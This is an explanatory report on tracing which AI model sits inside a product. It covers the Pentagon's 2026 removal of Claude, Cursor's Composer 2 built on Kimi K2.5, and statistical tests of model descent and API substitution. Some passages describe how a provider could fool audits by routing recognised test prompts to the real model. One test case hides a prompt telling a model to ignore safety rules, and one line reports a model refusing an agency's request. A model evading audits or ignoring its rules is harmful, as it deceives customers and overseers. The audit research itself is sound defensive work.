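Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the best argument against AI having had a role in the strike. Former military leaders said that the naval base would have been a fixed target, chosen in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

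This is good evidence that no model picked out the school. It is weaker evidence on whether Claude handled any material about the base, because Claude was mainly used to summarise reports, and officers read reports about old targets too. If a summary left out a warning, the people accused of ignoring the warning might never have seen it. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, but "humans, not AI" is still too simple, because the humans may have been reading a model's account of the intelligence.

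Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His answer fits the court's findings, since a company that cannot see the prompts would not know how Claude was used. His answer is therefore not evidence for or against Claude's involvement.

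It is not publicly known whether planners handled this target in Maven, whether Claude processed any document about it, which version of Claude was running, what instructions it had, or whether any reviewer relied on its output. Probably only the Pentagon and Palantir could find out, and only if their systems kept the requests and answers.

### The order to find and remove Claude

A little over an hour after Trump's announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. He gave the Pentagon six months to move to other suppliers but barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic in the meantime. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

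The order is the closest so far to a full-scale test of whether an organization can find a model nested in its vendors' software. The Pentagon could make removal a condition of its contracts, whereas companies searching for Log4j in 2021 mostly had to rely on their vendors' goodwill.

Most of the timetable comes from memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

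| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | – |
| 6 March | First Pentagon memo: remove everything within 180 days (by 2 September) | 7 |
| 2 April | Second memo: 180 days again (by 29 September) | 27 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 49 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory notifies its contractors | 49 |
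| 1 August | Those contractors must have reported all use of Anthropic's products | 23 |
| 1 September | They must have removed them | 31 |
| 29 September | Deadline for the whole Pentagon | 28 |

(The court's order gives 5 March as the date of the first memo; CBS News, Reuters and Breaking Defense all give 6 March.)

Agencies that gave their own staff direct access to Claude moved far faster than this. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, announced on 27 February that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The California court's order describes these steps and includes signs that some agencies still had to find where they relied on Anthropic. On 2 March the health department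 told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", and an internal State Department message called for removing Anthropic "as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.

The Department of Homeland Security used firewall blocks to keep its staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. Such a block stops employees from opening Claude in a browser, and it would also break any program on the department's own machines that calls Claude. But it would miss a vendor's web application that calls Claude from the vendor's servers, because those calls don't pass through the department's network. The insurer's own logs would miss such calls for the same reason.

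### What the contractors had to look for

On 25 February, before the ban, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how far they relied on Claude, and it planned to ask all its major contractors, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A spokesperson for Boeing's defence division told Axios that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. That may be a complete answer, but a company can use a model without having a contract with its developer, as the insurer does. Boeing's suppliers would have to help establish whether any software it buys from them contains Claude.

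The Air Force laboratory's notice covered all "products and services provided by Anthropic", and contractors were to report their findings through an online form. Breaking Defense noted that software companies subcontract to one another so often that a user may have no obvious way to tell that an application relies on Anthropic. Taking inventory can therefore be complicated, even before anything is removed.

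Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, made a similar point in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). The first memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Turner thought most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. One of his examples was open-source code that Anthropic had written. A contractor can have such code in its software without being Anthropic's customer or sending requests to Claude, so the code would not show up in invoices or network logs.

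Trade associations of government contractors told the California court in a brief that their members didn't know what rules applied where "Anthropic-assisted work product" was already part of what they sold. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a program last year, the program may contain nothing that shows this. To find out, the contractor would need a record from the time or the engineer's memory.

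Narrowing the ban to defence work also made the search for Claude harder in one respect. After the spring court rulings, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. A company with both Pentagon and other customers had to work out which of its products and teams used Claude for which contract, not just whether it used Claude at all.

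### When Claude left Maven

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified systems had moved. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

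If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had stopped using Claude by about 10 July, roughly 19 weeks after the announcement and about a month after the tests that Tech Times described. That is quick, but possible if Palantir had already prepared Maven to run other models.

The BBC's reporting in October does not fit easily with this. On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) presented the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude as news and named Maven as the system through which the Pentagon had used it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story, adds that the Pentagon had meant to finish removing Claude by the end of August but reportedly ran about two months late because Claude was in several systems. The removal was roughly on time for the revised deadline of 29 September.

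Both accounts could be right. Maven may have switched in the summer, and the BBC may have been describing the last tenth of the classified systems. Or most Maven users may have switched while some applications kept calling Claude into the autumn, since application developers choose their own models. Michael may also have been too optimistic. He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he had reason to present the change as finished. On 11 October Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact, but Palantir sells the ability to switch models. Neither man gave a date for Maven.

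The date of the change would matter to anyone investigating a decision made in, say, August, because the name on the screen was "Maven" both before and after. They would need Palantir's or the Pentagon's records to know whether a given summary came from Claude or one of its successors. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, so users evidently noticed differences between the models.

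### The rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 26 March the California court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under one law. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other. The California court made its decision final on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

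On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The judges disagreed partly about what an upstream company can do to a model after delivery. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and by then the government was arguing instead that Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" update. The majority in Washington still worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

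The California court's findings only partly resolve that worry. A model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening at the time, as the health agency found in 2025. Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's systems, but the weights of the model deployed there already reflected Anthropic's training choices. Testing before deployment is supposed to catch such refusals, but it can only catch those that testers think to provoke.

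### How much of the delay was search

Almost all the time spent removing Claude from Maven went on choosing, testing and installing replacements, during a war in which the military was using Claude. Everyone concerned knew that Claude was there, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off it. Pentagon officials had expected replacement to be difficult. One told Axios before the ban that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". The first memo allowed exemptions for critical activities with no viable alternative, which also suggests a worry about replacement. Michael blamed the difficulty on the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model.

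The contractors' case looks different because paperwork took up most of the time. The order took 98 days to pass down through the Air Force, from the second memo to the laboratory's notice. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the first half of that wait, in which the Air Force produced a memo of less than a page. The final 28 days were allowed for administration and contract changes.

Litigation probably explains the 27 days between the two memos. The second came a week after the California court's injunction and repeated the first almost word for word, but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The dates and the deleted phrase suggest that the injunction prompted the rewrite, though nobody has confirmed this. The lawsuits did not otherwise force the Pentagon to slow down, because the injunction still allowed it to change suppliers lawfully.

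That leaves the contractors 23 days to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, about 11% of the 214 days from the announcement to the final deadline. Some had heard from the laboratory earlier, and any contractor that followed the news could have started looking in February. The search may therefore have taken much more or much less than 23 days. A political announcement set the six-month limit before any inventory was done, and everyone lower in the chain planned to meet it. The timetable therefore doesn't show how long the search took, so it can't be compared with the Log4j figures.

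The effect of direct access is clearer. Agencies that had given their own staff Claude could block it in hours or days, while in July the laboratory was still asking its contractors where they had Claude. Bureaucracy explains some of that gap, but a department can switch off its own account without asking anyone, whereas a contractor with Claude three suppliers down its supply chain has to send questions and wait for answers.

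The search also had no reliable way to identify contractors that had missed Claude. The laboratory relied on contractors' own reports, and no published figures show how many found Claude, how many reported none, or how many of those were wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can expose hidden dependence by cutting off access, because every product that needs the model stops working. Anthropic could not do this for the copies on classified networks, and elsewhere it kept serving its commercial customers. A contractor that overlooked Claude in a supplier's product could have reported none in good faith, and the product would have kept working.

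## Cursor's Composer 2: a product name over another company's model

A contractor can learn whether a product uses Claude by asking its supplier, provided the supplier knows the answer and is willing to give it. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was a fine-tune of another company's model. Customers found out from a label that Cursor had left exposed.

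### The launch and the leak

Anysphere, which develops Cursor, had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers at the time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In its launch post, the company called Composer 2 "frontier-level" at coding and gave prices and test scores. It also credited the gains to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Continued pretraining means training an existing model on a large amount of new text, so a careful reader could have inferred that there was a base model, though the post didn't name it.

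A developer who posts as Fynn found the underlying model's name within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows what passes through. One request contained the identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download its weights. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

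Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the link within hours. He said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

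### Reading the identifier

| Piece | Likely meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts/anysphere/models` | A model stored under Anysphere's account with a hosting company | Fits Moonshot's statement about Fireworks |
| `kimi-k2p5` | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for "point" | Cursor and Moonshot confirmed it |
| `rl` | Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well | Cursor later described this training |
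| `0317` | 17 March, two days before the launch | A guess |
| `s515` | An experiment number, or perhaps a training step | A guess |
| `fast` | The faster version, which Cursor sold as the default | Matches the price list |

The blog WhyOps proposed the date and the experiment number, and Cursor doesn't seem to have confirmed either. The identifier contains no information about the continued pretraining or the system prompt.

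The model ID is also only a label that Cursor chose. Fynn advised Cursor to "At least rename the model ID", and if it had, he would have learned nothing from the same interception. Fynn was lucky that the name appeared in traffic leaving the user's computer. A proxy on the insurance adjuster's machine would show only his traffic to the claims platform.

Without the identifier, a bank choosing a coding tool that week would have known Composer 2's price and test scores, but not who made the base model, in which country, under what licence, or that Fireworks was involved. It might have found out soon anyway. Later that month Chan, Shalaby and colleagues (2026), who work at Cursor, named Kimi K2.5 in *Composer 2 Technical Report* and explained why they had picked it. They may always have meant to publish this, but the report came out after the leak, so nobody outside the company can tell.

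Cursor could easily have chosen a different base model, and customers would still have seen the name "Composer 2". In explaining its choice, Cursor names three candidates, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi came first on a test of coding knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek came first on the other two tests. Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, which helped decide the choice.

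### What a quarter of the compute means

Robinson's figure answers the charge that Cursor had merely put its own name on Kimi. It is a poor guide to how much of Kimi remains in the product, as Cursor's next model shows. Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, and Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85%. Call the compute behind Kimi K2.5 *K*. Then

Composer 2: total = K / 0.25 = 4K, of which Cursor spent 3K

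Composer 2.5: total = K / 0.15 ≈ 6.7K, of which Cursor spent about 5.7K.

The base model's share fell from 25% to 15%, although both models started from the same file. The percentage measures how much Cursor spent on extra training, so it would have fallen just as far if that training had achieved nothing.

Compute is also a loose measure of how much a model has changed. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks, and each round of attempts changes the weights slightly. Chan and colleagues sent Fireworks only the differences between one training step and the next, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights. That size does not measure the total change over the run, which included the continued pretraining.

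Test scores give a better idea of what the training did.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 does much better than Kimi on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. It only slightly exceeds the score Moonshot reported for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages. As expected, the improvement is largest on the kind of work Cursor trained for.

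### Whether it is still the same model

If "the same model" means the same weights, Composer 2 is not Kimi K2.5, since Cursor's training updated all of them. If it means the same behaviour, the answer depends on the task. If it means descent, Composer 2 comes from Kimi, and further training doesn't change that. Kimi is its parent in the graphs that Hopkins and colleagues drew.

Which meaning matters depends on why the deployer is asking, and for licence terms it is descent. Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, and the rule also covers derivative works. Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, was very probably above the revenue threshold, and VentureBeat suggested that it might not have met the requirement at first. The word "authorized" in Moonshot's statement may mean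 that Cursor had separate terms through Fireworks, but the statement gave no details, so customers could not tell from it whether the display rule applied.

A model's country of origin depends on the standard used. Customs rules often treat a product as made wherever enough of its value was added, so a model with three-quarters of its compute from an American company might count as American. That rule is sensible for tariffs, but a buyer who worries about Chinese models is usually worried about what Moonshot's training put into the weights. The American company's share of the compute can't show that later training removed it.

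Composer 2 may have inherited behaviour and flaws from Kimi K2.5, but only testing Composer itself can show which ones. Chan and colleagues describe rewards for correct and concise code, good communication, proper use of tools and speed, so any Kimi habit that affected these probably changed. A habit that seldom came up in coding sessions may have survived, or the training may have altered it by accident, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour it doesn't target. If someone discovers a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers will need to know that Composer is built on it so that they can ask whether Composer has the same flaw.

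### How to test whether one model descends from another

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can identify an exact copy of a model's weights but not a fine-tune, because changing a single weight changes the code completely. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, gives a better hint because a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's tokenizer team reportedly tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. This may be why The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, while most accounts credit Fynn. But a match isn't proof, because a company can borrow a tokenizer and train its own weights from scratch.

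Someone with both sets of weights can do much better. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffle the units, move their connections with them, and the model behaves exactly as before. Two models that started from separate random numbers have no reason to keep matching units in matching places, whereas a fine-tune inherits its parent's order. So the researchers measure how similar two models are, position by position, then shuffle one of them many times and measure again. If *b* of *T* shuffled copies are at least as similar as the original, then

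p = (b + 1) / (T + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, p is 0.01, meaning that a match this strong would occur at most once in a hundred times between independently trained models. Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one model had been trained much further, so they may also work in a case like Composer 2.

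A vendor that wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the units itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test lacks the first one's exact guarantee on false alarms, but it reliably found related models in their experiments. It could also identify the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

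Kimi's weights are public, so anyone who also had Composer 2's weights could run such a test. Cursor's customers don't have them, but Cursor does, and so did Fireworks, which received each update during training.

Without the weights, a tester has to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counted how often they chose the same next token. Because any two decent models agree fairly often, they also measured how often the child agreed with unrelated models, and identified the suspected parent as the real one only if it agreed with the child significantly more often than those models did. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the parent-child pairs they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of all the real pairs.

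Those rates would be worse for a customer who suspects nobody in particular. Suppose the test catches 85% of true descendants and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models (the 5% is invented). If half the pairs tested are related, then 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.025), or 94%, of the flagged pairs are correct, in line with the published figure. If only one pair in twenty is related, this falls to 0.0425 / (0.0425 + 0.0475), or 47%. A customer who checks a product against every open-weight model is much closer to the second case.

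The models in that study also had at most 4 billion parameters (weights), while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. And a Cursor customer reaches Composer through Cursor's own system prompt and tools, which shape the output before any comparison begins. The output test is therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. (Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names is a separate problem.)

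Models can also be related without sharing any weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and the new model can pick up some of the other's behaviour. In July a White House official said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). If so, some of the behaviour Cursor's customers get from a Chinese base model may have come from American models, and comparing weights would not reveal it.

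### The House report on Chinese models

Cursor was one of three case studies in a congressional investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published their joint report in November. The committees' Republican chairmen wrote it to argue for an American alternative, but it is based partly on documents and briefings from the companies.

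Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

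The committees found such use hard to track because a free download leaves no invoice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. As with Log4j, downloads are a poor measure of how many products use a model.

The chairmen accept that companies have good reasons to choose these models. Their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. The standard version of Composer 2, for example, launched at a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6 for the same amount of text. Cursor also needed weights it could retrain, and in March VentureBeat found few Western options of comparable size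 and quality.

Control over hosting may matter most. The committees agree that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The developer also can't withdraw or alter a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Airbnb can therefore know which weights it used to summarise a given call, provided it keeps a record, whereas the insurer has no way to do this with its cloud company's fine-tune. Open weights make a model easier to trace for the company that runs it, but they can make it harder to trace for that company's customers, because the weights can pass from product to product under new names.

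The chairmen's proposals include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. With a truthful bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have seen the name "Kimi K2.5" on the first day. But the vendor would write it, and a customer without the model's weights would have trouble checking it. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would give vendors a stronger reason to omit them.

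### How long removal would take

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen are more cautious in their foreword. They apply that timescale and cost to earlier foreign technology, chiefly the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

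The evidence suggests that replacing an embedded model takes months. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified systems off Claude. Cursor may need longer because it would have to repeat its additional training on a new base model. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it gave no timetable, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August.

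These estimates all come from organisations that knew which models they had. The foreword also says that renamed and adapted models are far harder to trace than equipment, which is a better reason to think replacement would take years than the comparison with Huawei. A company that bought a product built on a renamed Qwen or Kimi might not know it, just as many organisations did not know where they had Log4j, and it would not start its six months of replacement work until somebody told it.

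## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Cursor gave an existing model a new name. Some endpoints do the opposite, keeping a well-known model's name while something else produces the answers. A customer's software requests the model by name through an API, the interface programs use to send each other requests. It gets text back, but the text doesn't prove which weights produced it.

### Why the label and the model come apart

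A provider that serves something other than the model it names usually does so to cut costs. It can quantize the model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits, for example, instead of 16. The compressed version needs less memory, often runs faster and behaves almost the same. A provider can also use a smaller model from the same family without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also gives a more innocent reason, which is that the provider may send a request to a less busy version when the one the customer asked for is overloaded. Providers also update models and serving software without announcing it.

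*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Only two disclosed any technique that could change the models' answers.

### The test, step by step

Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt saying they were Meta's Llama, the models mostly identified themselves as Llama. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Even with randomness turned off, none of the API providers' answers to 100 questions exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

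Testers therefore compare many answers at once. Tests of descent, such as those that could link Composer 2 to Kimi, look for a family resemblance, whereas these tests ask whether an endpoint behaves exactly like one particular model. The method of Gao and colleagues is the starting point for much of the later work:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
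2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, which the tester runs from the public weights, and ten from the endpoint with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same text.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources.
5. Check whether chance alone could produce a distance that large.

The distance is

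(average match within the trusted answers) + (average match within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two).

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12% of positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 10%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.04. To check whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the tester mixes the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. At that threshold, an endpoint that serves the model it names still fails about one test in twenty.

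### What the tests catch and miss

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on differences they had created themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. It always detected a swap between two unrelated models, and detected swaps within the Llama family about three times in four. It detected a fine-tune more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. Even fine-tuning on computer code changed the Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect.

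They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A failure shows that the answers differ without showing why, so it could mean compression, a wrongly implemented setting or a different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together knew nothing of the research before publication.)

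Cai and colleagues got much weaker results for 8-bit compression alone, which changes a model less than a swap does. On smaller models, the same test detected compression less than 20% of the time. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, no more often than one serving only the original model. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, and these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

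Compression that nobody detects can still do harm. Average quality may barely change. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. But a test of a few hundred answers can easily miss a change that affects one medical file in a thousand, and such a change matters because the insurer refuses claims individually.

A dishonest provider can also evade testing by sending any well-known exam questions or repeated prompts it recognises to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to spot. The tester takes 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and puts each to the endpoint once and to the trusted copy 100 times. The tester scores every answer by how far down its words appear in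 the trusted copy's ranked list of likely next words, then notes where the endpoint's score falls among the trusted copy's 100 scores for the same question. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally likely to land anywhere from first to last. If the positions bunch together over many questions, the endpoint differs from the trusted copy in some way.

The table compares this rank test with the test of Gao and colleagues, each using 100 queries to the endpoint. The figures are catch rates averaged over every level of substitution, from none to all, so even a very good test scores below 1.

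| Hidden change | Rank test | Test of Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 0.89 | 0.76 |

A hidden prompt was easier to detect than any compression, while 8-bit compression of Gemma was nearly undetectable with either test. Trivial differences can cause false alarms. One provider's answers lacked a leading space, and the older test rejected them every time. After Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

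### Resold and "shadow" APIs

The worst results come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three of them, for a total of 24 endpoints.

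The researchers sent each endpoint a set of questions and matched the answers against a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one they named. At two services, "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price. When the researchers tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the model they named. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. The evidence for which model was substituted is weaker, because the model actually served may be missing from the library.

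Passing the identity check didn't guarantee the expected behaviour. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy through them on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that existing identity tests don't check how much reasoning a customer gets. Customers can't rely on the token counts on their bills either, because a reseller can alter the usage figures it passes on.

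The researchers limit their conclusions to the three services they tested between September and December 2025, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for the industry. Those three were popular, but most of the 17 belong to individuals who don't reveal who they are. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, flagged a smaller share, 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms.

Openly operating providers almost always differ slightly from one another, even when they serve the same model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that serve the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs and attributed the differences to compression and low-level software. The insurer's cloud company is probably more like these providers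 than the shadow services, but the insurer could not tell if the summary vendor had bought from a reseller.

### When only some of the answers come from another model

A provider can save money and run less risk by swapping only some answers. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the model that the customer paid for, *R* that of the substitute, and *q* the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer then receives answers from

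(1 − q)P + qR,

and the difference between this mixture and *P* is

(1 − q)P + qR − P = q(R − P).

So the measurable difference shrinks by the factor *q*. (The formula of Gao and colleagues squares the difference, so their figure shrinks by *q*², but the number of answers needed comes out the same.) The random error in an average of *n* answers shrinks only as 1/√n. To keep the difference equally clear against the error, q√n has to stay constant, which gives

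answers needed = (answers needed for a complete swap) / q².

If 250 answers are enough to detect a complete swap, detecting a 10% swap takes about 100 times as many, or 25,000, and a 1% swap takes 2.5 million. At the price Gao and colleagues paid, the 10% audit would still cost less than $100. Time and secrecy are bigger obstacles than money, because a provider is likely to notice 25,000 requests to continue the same 25 fragments and may update the model before the tester has finished.

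The number of queries needed to detect a swap grows only as 1/q, rather than 1/q², if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the real model almost never gives, because a single such answer reveals the swap. If the substitute does this with probability *t*, about 3 / (q × t) queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin look for these answers by asking models for random digits, since models are bad at randomness and each has its own biases. They mixed the answers of commercial models and measured how many queries it took to reliably tell mixed endpoints from unmixed ones.

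| Share of answers swapped | Queries needed (median, rounded) | If the need grew as 1/q² from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 32 | 128 |
| 5% | 64 | 512 |

These figures are for pairs of models with clearly different habits. Of the 272 pairs tested, 54 were too similar. Many of these were close relatives, which are the substitutes a provider would most naturally choose. For the other 218 pairs, a stricter version of the test, which fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, caught 30% swaps 85% of the time using 80 queries. Requests for random digits also look unlike ordinary traffic, so a provider could learn to recognise them. Ordinary prompts would be harder to spot, but they need many more queries.

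This arithmetic assumes that the provider substitutes another model at random. But the summary vendor's router chooses a model by file length, so a tester who sent only short files would never reach the one that handled the postal worker's 60 pages. The tests also cannot show which model wrote a particular summary. If the insurer learned that 10% of March's answers came from a substitute, and knew nothing else, it could say only that the postal worker's summary had a 10% chance of being one of them.

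### Why nesting makes the test harder

The tests above require a tester who knows which model the endpoint is supposed to serve, has a trusted copy of it, can send any prompt and sees the raw answer. The insurer meets none of these conditions. Its screen is labelled "Claim summary" and doesn't name a model.

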